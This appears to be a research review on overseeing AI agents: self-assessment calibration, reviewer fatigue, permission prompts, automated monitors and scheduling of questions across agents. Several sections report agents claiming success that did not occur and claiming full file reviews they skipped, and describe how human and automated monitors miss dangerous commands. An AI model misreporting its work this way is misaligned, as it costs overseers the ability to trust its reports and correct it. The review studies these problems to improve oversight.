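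Experience helped some models. Each model could see the results of its earlier contracts, and by the fifth contract Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, which was the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned about nothing. The models that improved did so mostly by declining more contracts, and they got little better at telling good ones from bad ones. An agent shown its record of failures might similarly ask its overseer more questions, but not necessarily choose them better.

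Barkan and colleagues also had models work through 499 longer software tasks and asked for an estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite in Claude Opus 4.5, but they had a copy of the agent judge a record of the work, whereas Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to, which would explain the rising confidence.

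In these longer tasks, the estimates of four of the ten model settings, all of them OpenAI's, distinguished successes from failures significantly better after the work than at the first step. But models that reasoned before answering were no better at predicting their success than models that did not. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now about a year old.

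### False reports of success

If an agent doesn't ask for help during the work, the overseer's next chance to catch a failure is the final report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied what agents wrote after failing. One of its datasets contains 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical false success, the agent told the customer a refund was on its way, but the database contained no refund.

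False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and about 47% in retail tasks. Across all the customer-service tasks, their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's written reasoning often contained arguments that an action must have worked, but no check of whether it had.

In telecommunications tasks, where the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was solved, only 3% of failures were false successes. That check may have discouraged false reports, but Advani studied only one such setting, with 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in other ways too.

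In a second set of records, from older models such as GPT-4o using email, shopping and music apps, the rate was 75.8%. This figure covers only failed runs in which the agent explicitly recorded success or failure, and only agent designs that sometimes recorded failure.

Newer models also give false reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of proofs. Each set was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers also asked each model to report what its review had covered, and compared the report with a log of the files it had opened.

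Agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because it claimed full coverage or did not mention the unread files. The table shows the eight proprietary models.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report |
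|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 96% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five kinds of review, so its figures come from 40 runs, while each of the other models had 100.

Falsely claiming a complete review is different from making a bad forecast. An agent may have no way of knowing that its code will fail a hidden test, but its context already contains the record of which files it opened. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

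The rates apply to demanding reviews and probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the file sets to make thorough reading tedious, because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behavior. One of the same models, Claude Fable 5, did much better on an easier test, which asked models to summarize a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that in Anthropic's own tests it wrote a dishonest summary in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

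The two results for Claude Fable 5 are compatible because Anthropic's test gave the agent failures to summarize, while the file reviews required it to mention work it had not done. An overseer may therefore get an honest answer to "did the tests pass?" and still not learn that the agent skipped a third of the files. Overstated success was also the most common kind of false report in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), at 69.3% of 339 false or unsupported claims. Incident reports address more directly whether agents also hide things deliberately.

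### Agents that confidently pursue the wrong goal

An agent can also competently pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, a character earns a reward by reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the far right during training, the agent learns to run to the right. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent jumps over it and keeps running. The agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training, which is called goal misgeneralization.

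Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such a program ask for help from a second program that had trained with the coin in varying places. They first tried five rules based on how unsure the program was about its next action. All five improved the results, but the program mostly asked for help after it had gone wrong. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, then asked repeatedly at the far right wall, where the coin had been during its training.

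Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of these rules for the same amount of help, and about as well as rules triggered by unusual images or unusual patterns inside the program's network. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought in the helper early in the level, before the program had made its mistake.

To test whether better timing was possible, two controllers were trained in the test version of the game, which an overseer could not normally do in advance. The first received the game's images and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The second received only the program's internal features and asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The original program had apparently never learned to represent the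 coin, since running right was enough to earn the reward, and so could not become unsure about where the coin was.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks. Their results suggest that the problem is not limited to one game. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability often matched or beat more elaborate methods. In 15 of the 19 environments, controllers trained under test conditions did better when they could see the environment than when they relied only on the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Agents trained only to act alone seem to have learned little about when they needed help.

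These were small game-playing programs, and language models represent far more of their surroundings, but the GPT models in HiL-Bench were similarly confident when wrong. The CoinRun result gives overseers a reason to use part of the budget on checks that do not depend on the agent's own uncertainty, and to make some of them early. The random questions in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm offer the same protection, but random checks can only supplement signals that identify the dangerous steps.

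### Recalibration, separate reviewers and training

Recalibration is the easiest way to correct an agent's confidence estimates. The overseer records past estimates and results, then replaces each new estimate with the success rate of past tasks that had similar estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that this reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to 1. Looking for bugs reduced the gap only to 30 points.

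However, recalibration keeps the tasks in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination. With an AUROC of 0.58 and a success rate of 35%, a calibrated estimate would be close to 35% on almost every task. The 70% rule would then send nearly every task to the overseer. This would correctly indicate that the agent often fails, but it wouldn't help the overseer choose which tasks to check first.

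Recalibration is more useful for agents that already rank their work well. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models judged their own progress while controlling agents that act in an environment, as a robot would. They were generally overconfident, but their AUROC ranged from 0.53, which is near chance, to 0.93. For a model at the upper end, an overseer who corrected the inflated confidence would have a good guide to what needed checking. An overseer therefore has to measure discrimination for the particular model and kind of task before relying on the model's self-assessments.

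A separate reviewer can catch some failures, but using a different model doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. When Kaddour and colleagues asked all three models for estimates before the work, the models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5.2-Codex's code an average 91% chance of success and its own code 72%.

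Advani asked five language models to identify false successes in the customer-service records. None reached an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A simple statistical classifier, trained on the wording of labeled examples, reached about 0.83 on new tasks. A person who reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, and half of the conversations they read would be false alarms.

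Advani reports that the best language-model reviewer would find only 13% of false successes at the same review rate, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. Almost half of the language model's test sample was false successes, so even a perfect reviewer could have found only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of the sample. The AUROC values are a fairer comparison and still favor the classifier. But the classifier's AUROC fell below 0.7 when it moved between airline and retail tasks without new examples, and rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed its verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

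The overseer may not need a judgment to check claims about what an agent did. Smyth and colleagues used an ordinary program that read the log to measure which files an agent had opened. The same kind of check could flag an incomplete review before the overseer reads the report, and it would take almost none of the overseer's attention. It would not show whether the agent understood the files.

Training could make the estimates themselves better. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to complete a household task in a text game. If c is the stated chance and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main part of the reward for each estimate was

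1 − (c − Y)².

This reward is highest on average when the agent states the true chance. If that chance is 20%, an agent that states 20% earns 0.84 on average, and one that states 80% earns 0.48.

Training reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, without lowering the success rate. Much of this improvement came from the model learning that it usually fails, and a constant low estimate would have achieved that part too. But the model's estimates in the first three steps also distinguished successes from failures better after training, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

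The model had learned to recognize which tasks it was likely to fail. It did not get better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, although in a second game it showed some of this ability early on. Such an agent could help an overseer decide which tasks to delegate, but it would be less useful for noticing when a normally manageable task was going wrong.

Over a whole attempt, counting steps predicted failure at least as well as the trained model's confidence, because failing attempts ran longer. An overseer could treat an unusually long run as a warning without asking the agent anything. But the step count can't help predict failure in the first few steps, when stepping in would save the most work.

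It is also uncertain whether honesty learned in training carries over to other kinds of work. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier trained its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Yet 93.6% of the incomplete file reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. This does not show that the training had no effect, because there was no comparison model without it. Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the rest of training favors reports that look complete, because a grader who sees only the report may rate an admitted gap below a false claim of full coverage. If they are right, graders would need to check reports against the record of the work, as an overseer would.

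## Studies and models of overseers with limited attention

Torrey and Taylor's teacher program gives its thousandth piece of advice as reliably as its first, and each piece uses one unit of the budget. But a human overseer may need seconds for one check and an hour for another, and after approving fifty requests may barely read the next one. If several agents share the same person, the others must also wait while that person answers one of them.

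### How much work a check takes

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent received tracking data on fruit flies and had to compare their speeds with a small light on and off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the allowed margin. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

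Comparing the final numbers with the expected ones was quick, but checking the method meant reconstructing the run. The records of such runs can be long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the easternmost and westernmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

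An expert can sometimes find a check that takes much less effort. In another task, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in alternation. If they didn't, he knew immediately that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But this plot would not reveal a shift of one video frame in every label, which can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The code still runs without errors, and the graphs still look plausible.

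These cases are too few to establish how often low-effort checks miss errors, and they all come from one laboratory, but they show why the number of checks is a poor measure of effort. The attention-cost formula in *Ask Less, Ask Better* partly corrects for this, but it gives equal weight to a person's first question and their fiftieth.

### What monitoring does to people

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies findings from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, to the oversight of agents. The best known is Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983). The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over when it matters most. Operators also become complacent about systems that usually work and tend to accept a system's suggestions even when these are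 wrong.

People who only watch a system also lose track of what it is doing. When an agent that has been working for two hours asks a question, the person must find out what it has done before answering. An advice budget leaves out this extra work. A more capable agent needs help less often, so there is more to catch up on each time.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations rotate overseers, train them to recognize signs of fatigue and give them regular practice at the underlying work. Regular practice conflicts with a small advice budget, since an overseer who answers fewer questions gets less practice. Their position paper draws mostly on research about other kinds of automation and reports no experiment of its own. It shares an author with *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the two are not fully independent.

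### How people supervise agents in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate is not proof of carelessness, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

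The ways people avoid the prompts are better evidence. About half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow almost anything, such as any Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission prompts switched off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that the share of sessions in which users approve everything automatically rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones.

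Users look more closely at plans, and reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A rejected plan may be harmless, since people also reject plans when they prefer another approach. Still, a plan appears less often than a permission prompt and covers many actions at once, so reading it is probably a better use of attention than reading fifty commands. Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions similarly found that people make most of the planning decisions and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to carry them out. But reading a plan won't expose every problem. In the fruit fly task, the expected plan was simple, and the agent departed from it while working. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

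In Anthropic's data on the hardest tasks, Claude Code's own requests for clarification outnumber people's interruptions by more than two to one. Much of the oversight of difficult work therefore depends on the agent noticing that it needs help, and agents did this unreliably in the tests of self-assessment.

Many organizations have given their agents less autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who had built 86 agents that were in use or in pilot trials. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. The researchers collected the data from April to November 2025, mostly from people they reached through their own networks and events.

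Johnston and colleagues report that on June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. For employees at the 99th percentile, the recent daily total was about 71 hours, because many agents ran at the same time. Someone who spent an entire eight-hour workday supervising 71 hours of agent work would have less than seven minutes for each hour of it. Some heavy users told Axios that supervising several agents at once leaves them mentally fried (*Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, 2026), but these studies did not measure fatigue.

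### An experiment with 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands and whether they get worse at it during a session. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

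The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not depend on session length.

The decline suggests fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failures, because even fresh reviewers missed 83% of the dangerous commands. Limiting the number of prompts might prevent the drop in detection from 17% to 5%, but these testers would still miss most dangerous commands.

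Adding the testers to the automated check would also have helped little, raising the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. These commands seem to have been harder for people too, although that inference rests on only six catches.

These results call for caution. The testers worked in an artificial environment where deleting a file would have done them no harm, and developers may read more carefully when their own project is at risk. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Anthropic does not state whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start, which would explain part of the decline.

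Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Anthropic acknowledges in its earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. In that evaluation, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

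If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and every blocked action goes to the overseer, these rates imply about four false alarms and 0.83 dangerous actions to review per 1,000 actions. Roughly one request in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 if the overseer reviewed every action. In Claude Code, the person sees even fewer requests, because the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed after a block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval.

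### Several agents that share one person

A filter reduces the number of requests, but the remaining ones may still arrive together. Wang and colleagues model this situation. Each agent has a task with one missing fact and some independent work that doesn't require it. In each period, the agent can search existing records for the fact or do one unit of independent work. It can also send the person a question and keep working or searching while it waits. If the search succeeds, the agent withdraws the question. The person is available in each period with probability a and can answer one question at a time.

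A search becomes less promising each time it fails. If the fact is in the records with probability p, and a search finds it with probability α (alpha) when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this chance falls from 30% to 21% after one failure and to 14% after two. An agent that has asked and has no other work should keep searching while the person is unavailable as long as

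q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

Here η (eta) is the number of points deducted for the person's answer, w for each period of delay, and c for each search. The person is available in any given period with probability a, so the expected wait is 1/a periods. If η and w are both 1 and a is 0.5, a successful search saves 1 + 2 = 3 points. If c is 0.1, searching is worthwhile while the chance of success is above 3.3%, so the agent gives up after five failures.

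When an agent has work it can do without the answer to its question, asking sooner can be better because the answer may arrive while it works. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of such work is added, although the agent behaves optimally in both cases. So an agent that asks more often is not necessarily wasting the person's attention.

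With several agents, someone also has to decide which question to answer first. Suppose the person is always available, asking a question and getting an answer deducts 0.10 points in total, and a search deducts 0.01. One search is enough to show whether the fact is in the records. Neither agent has any other work.

- Agent A's task costs 4 points for each period of delay. Its search has a 75% chance of success.
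- Agent B's task costs 1 point for each period of delay. Its search has a 10% chance of success.

Both tasks are unfinished in the first period, which costs 5 points. If the person answers A while B searches, B will still need an answer in the second period with probability 0.9. The expected total is

5 + 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.10) = 6.100.

If the person answers B while A searches, it is

5 + 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.25 × (4 + 0.10) = 6.135.

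With only A and B, answering A first is better by 0.035 points. Adding agent C, which loses 0.5 points per period and whose fact is not in any record, makes answering B first better. C waits through the first period in either case. It waits another period if the agent left searching fails, which happens 90% of the time if that agent is B and 25% of the time if it is A. Answering A first therefore loses C an extra 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325 points on average, far more than the 0.035 points it saves. The total expected loss is now 7.650 points if A is answered first and 7.360 if B is.

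The best order has reversed even though A and B are unchanged. Any rule that scores each question based only on its own agent must therefore get one of the two cases wrong. The value of advice in Pac-Man, the chance of a mistake times the loss it would cause, is such a score.

Wang and colleagues' own policy calculates the best plan for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, and uses the difference to penalize each question for the delay it causes in other tasks. If two agents can only wait for the person, the penalty is the smaller of their delay costs divided by a, the fraction of the time the person is available. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, the penalty is 1/0.5 = 2 points.

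They tested this policy on 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each. Its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. The table shows how much it saved compared with other rules.

| Alternative rule | Average saving |
|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 30.6% |
| Search once, then ask | 28.7% |
| Weigh searching against asking for each agent separately | 1.1% |

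The last row shows that coordination between agents accounts for very little of the large savings. Most of them come from choosing sensibly between searching and asking, which each agent can do alone. Coordination matters more when there are more agents. In a separate simulation, it saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. Someone with three or four agents would lose little on average by letting each decide for itself when to ask.

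They also had language-model agents carry out sets of four purchasing tasks. When searching was expensive, coordination saved 11.2% on average if the person was available only a quarter of the time, and nothing if the person was always available. The 11.2% figure is imprecise because it averages very different results from ten sets of tasks, but it is close to the model's prediction of 9.4%.

The person in this model answers every question correctly, never tires, and takes questions one at a time, whereas people often deal with several in one sitting.

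### When escalating more lets more danger through

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who does tire. A guard program gives a risk score to each of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. It lets actions below a threshold run and escalates the rest. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

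where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for 25 reviews, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

| Capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data, and also decided which actions to label dangerous. To estimate how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles. It labeled 87 actions safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer but only 45 as the "cautious" one. The actions were deliberately difficult, and 83 of the 125 counted as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

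Escalating less helps only if the guard leaves out mostly harmless actions, so that the dangerous ones reach the reviewer earlier. Fatigue alone does not produce the result, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches 20% of the dangerous actions they see, and dropping reviews at random would let more dangerous actions through. The benefit therefore depends on how well the guard can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, and agents were often poor at such distinctions when they judged their own work.

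The next table shows this with a simplified calculation that assumes dangerous actions are spread evenly through the list. The middle column uses Turan's curve with a capacity of 25. The last column uses a curve that starts at 17%, falls steadily to 5% by the 50th review and then stays there, roughly as in Anthropic's experiment.

| What the reviewer sees | Danger let through, Turan's curve | Danger let through, curve based on Anthropic's testers |
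|---|---|---|
| All 125 actions | 52% | 93% |
| 80 actions chosen at random | 59% | 94% |
| Only the 83 dangerous actions | 37% | 91% |

A perfect guard makes a large difference if reviewers follow Turan's curve, but almost none if they are like Anthropic's testers, who miss most dangerous actions even when fresh. Turan acknowledges that assuming a perfectly reliable fresh reviewer is optimistic. Reducing the number of requests makes sense for an overseer who reads carefully at first and then tires, but one who never reads carefully needs requests that are easier to judge, or a different way of checking.

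### Counting a budget when quality falls

The value of a budget of 100 reviews therefore varies widely with the reviewer, and the harm the reviews can be expected to prevent is a more informative measure than their number. If d is the chance that an action is dangerous, h is the harm it would do and r is the reviewer's current chance of catching it, a review prevents r × d × h on average. Each review also takes the person's time and effort, delays other agents and lowers the quality of later reviews.

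The third part can be the largest. Suppose the reviewer currently catches 80% of dangerous actions, each review lowers this rate by two percentage points, and two dangerous actions will come up later in the session, each doing 100 points of harm if missed. Reviewing one more action now adds 2 × 0.02 × 100 = 4 points of expected harm later. If that action has a 1% chance of being dangerous, reviewing it prevents only 0.8 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.8 points of expected harm. Even if the review takes no time, it does more good than harm only when the chance of danger is above 5%.

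For reviewers like Anthropic's testers, each review prevents less harm but also reduces later quality less. A fall from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts is about 0.24 points per prompt, so an extra review lowers later quality by 0.48 points. A fresh reviewer prevents 17 points of harm when an action is certain to be dangerous, so a review breaks even when the chance of danger is about 3%. In both cases, routine approvals use up attention needed for later, more dangerous requests. The threshold should fall toward the end of a session, when fewer reviews remain to be affected.

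Falling quality is also a reason to put the most important checks first. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the origins of failure in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its effect became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. The model was instructed to find the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, which favors early errors. But the result agrees with the experiments on timing, in which early answers about the goal were the most valuable.

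Someone who supervises one agent thus benefits from checking early, when the person is fresh and there is less work to redo. Someone who supervises several can stagger the agents' starting times so that these checks do not all happen at once.

It is unclear how quickly a tired reviewer recovers. Turan's reviewer never recovers, and Anthropic did not report testing the effect of a break. An organization could measure this for its own overseers with Anthropic's method, occasionally showing them a dangerous request that cannot run and recording how often they reject it at different points in the day. It could use the results to decide how many reviews to assign before a break, which it cannot work out from a fixed number of questions per task.

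## Evidence on advisors who are less able than the agents they advise

Even a rested and attentive overseer can give bad advice if the agent understands the task better. Mistake correcting doesn't allow for this, because the student is treated as wrong whenever its intended action differs from the teacher's. However, Torrey and Taylor tested teachers with less potential than their students, and the results were encouraging.

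### Weak teachers and strong students in Pac-Man

Teachers that averaged about 2,600 points helped students that could reach 3,800, but only when they used mistake correcting or predictive advising. These two rules presumably helped because they wasted little advice on moves the student would have made anyway.

The best importance threshold for this pair was 250, the highest that Torrey and Taylor report, so the teacher gave advice only when it expected a wrong move to be very harmful, such as when a ghost was close by. Even a teacher with a crude view of the maze can probably recognize those situations.

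These teachers did best when they used up their advice quickly, before the students surpassed them. The teacher was therefore still the better player when it gave the advice, though weaker than its student would become. This limits how far the result applies to agents such as Codex or Claude Code, which arrive already trained and so may be better than their overseers from the first question.

Fachantidis and colleagues examined what makes a good teacher. They trained six programs that differed mainly in how they valued later rewards. Five used a discount factor γ (gamma), which multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value, and at 0.999 for 99%. The sixth program used no discount and compared rewards with its long-run average. Each program played 500 games alone:

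| Program | Average score | Standard deviation divided by average |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 3,634 | 0.33 |
| γ = 0.05 | 2,754 | 0.44 |
| γ = 0.2 | 2,668 | 0.47 |
| γ = 0.999 | 2,608 | 0.28 |
| γ = 0.6 | 2,585 | 0.48 |
| No discount | 2,493 | 0.28 |

Each program then taught students with each of the five discount factors, giving one piece of advice every four steps. The two most helpful teachers were the ones with the steadiest scores, and the best teacher was not the best player. One of these two was the weakest player, which improved every kind of student. Some other pairings did harm; for example, a teacher with γ = 0.2 made students with the same γ significantly worse.

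Steadiness may matter because the student makes its own moves between pieces of advice, and a risky move may pay off only with expert follow-up. But the evidence that steadiness matters more than skill is weak. Among 30 further teachers trained in the same way, teaching success correlated at −0.3 with relative variation in scores and at +0.3 with average score. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, and only barely.

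An organization that chooses overseers by how well they do the job themselves could therefore choose badly. It could instead measure how well agents perform with each person's advice. *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a 2026 paper on supervisors weaker than their students, likewise recommends choosing supervisors by what the student inherits from them.

### Why bad advice washed out

Zhan and Taylor (2015), in *Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains*, proved that a limited amount of advice cannot change a student's final performance, however bad the advice is. The proof builds on older theorems about two common learning algorithms, under which the student's Q-values settle on the correct ones if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and shrinks its adjustments at a suitable rate. A teacher with a budget of 1,000 can give bad advice on at most 1,000 steps, leaving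 infinitely many steps without advice. By the same argument, good advice cannot raise final performance either.

Advice changes which moves the student tries, but the student still learns what those moves are worth from the game's score. Suppose a teacher recommends a move worth 400 points when another is worth 900. The student gives up 500 points once, but its estimate for the advised move shifts toward the correct value of 400, so it has no reason to choose that move again.

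Bad advice can also distort the student's estimates of other moves. If a teacher sends Pac-Man into a ghost right after a good move, the good move looks worse. If this leaves an error of 500 points, and each repetition of the move without interference removes a tenth of the remaining error, about 61 points remain after 20 repetitions and fewer than 3 after 50. Random exploration ensures that the student eventually repeats the move even though it looks bad.

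Zhan and Taylor tested this with deliberately terrible teachers. In one experiment, a student had to walk along a row of 50 positions to the goal at the right end, losing a point per step. The teacher told it 1,000 times to go left. In Pac-Man, the teacher waited until the student was about to make a mistake and then recommended the move with the lowest Q-value.

| Teacher | Row: final score | Row: total over training | Pac-Man: final score | Pac-Man: total over training |
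|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −54.0 | −29,007 | 3,747 | 341,791 |
| None | −54.1 | −42,355 | 3,767 | 318,073 |
| Random | −54.6 | −41,671 | 3,650 | 313,151 |
| Terrible | −54.3 | −43,965 | 3,775 | 307,926 |

The terrible teachers barely affected the final scores, but they made learning less efficient. In Pac-Man, the total score over training was 3% lower than without a teacher. In the row, each piece of good advice saved about 13 steps, while each piece of terrible advice wasted fewer than two. The waste was small because a step to the left takes only one step to undo.

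One Pac-Man result fits the theorem less well. Students with a random teacher finished 117 points below students with no teacher, a gap of about three standard errors if the reported spread is across the 30 runs. The theorem describes behavior in the limit, though, and 1,000 games may be too few to approach it.

Because advice cannot change the policy the student eventually learns, Fachantidis and colleagues argue that a teacher should be judged by how fast it brings the student to the student's own best policy. The policy of a very different teacher is the wrong standard, since the student may be unable to sustain it. Plaut and colleagues, however, measure regret against the mentor in their proofs, so an agent that gave up better judgment to copy a mediocre mentor would have no regret.

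### When no reward corrects the advice

The convergence theorem requires endless repetition, which is impossible if following one bad answer can delete the only copy of a database. A deployed agent also usually does a job once, without a score after each step. If it treats the overseer's answers as binding, nothing tests whether they were right.

Some jobs supply a partial substitute. If an overseer recommends a software library and the program's tests then fail, the agent can report the failure and suggest a different library. But tests check only what someone wrote them to check, and an agent under a binding instruction may work around failures instead of reporting them. If the agent stores answers for later, as in the review step that Zhang and colleagues added, a wrong answer can also affect decisions the overseer never sees.

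The value of a binding answer then depends on who is more often right. Let p be the chance that the agent would choose correctly alone, q the chance that the overseer's answer is correct, and L the loss from a wrong choice. The answer helps when the agent is wrong and the overseer is right, and hurts when it is the other way round. The difference between those two chances is always q − p, so the answer is worth

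(q − p) × L,

minus the cost of asking. The earlier formula for the value of advice in Pac-Man is the special case in which the teacher is always right. With q = 1, advice can never do harm, and importance and likely mistakes are all that matter. With q below p, the overseer does the most harm where the most is at stake.

Mistake correcting does not stop a less able teacher from making the student worse. If the teacher overrules every disagreement, the student ends up making the teacher's choices, and the student's success rate falls to the teacher's rate, q. To help a stronger agent, the overseer has to overrule it only in the kinds of decisions where the overseer is more reliable.

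The agent could also treat an answer as evidence. If there are two options and the agent and overseer make errors independently, the agent should switch to the overseer's answer only when the overseer's reliability exceeds the agent's confidence in its own answer. Bad advice then wastes little more than the time spent giving it. However, this requires the agent to know its own reliability. An agent as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro was in Kaddour and colleagues' software tests would usually ignore an overseer who was right 60% of the time. Measured accuracy on each kind of decision is a better basis than the agent's confidence for choosing whether answers should be binding or advisory.

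### Training strong models on weak supervision

A stronger model can sometimes learn to outperform its supervisor even without a true reward, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarizes the original 2023 experiment, in which Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model using only the answers of a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model outperformed its supervisor and recovered a substantial fraction of the gap between the two.

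For example, suppose a supervisor labels 20 similar cases and gets four wrong. If the errors are scattered, a student that learns one rule for all 20 will probably learn the right one, because 16 labels support it. If the supervisor gets one kind of case wrong every time, the labels provide no evidence of the right answer for those cases, and the student can only rely on what it already knew.

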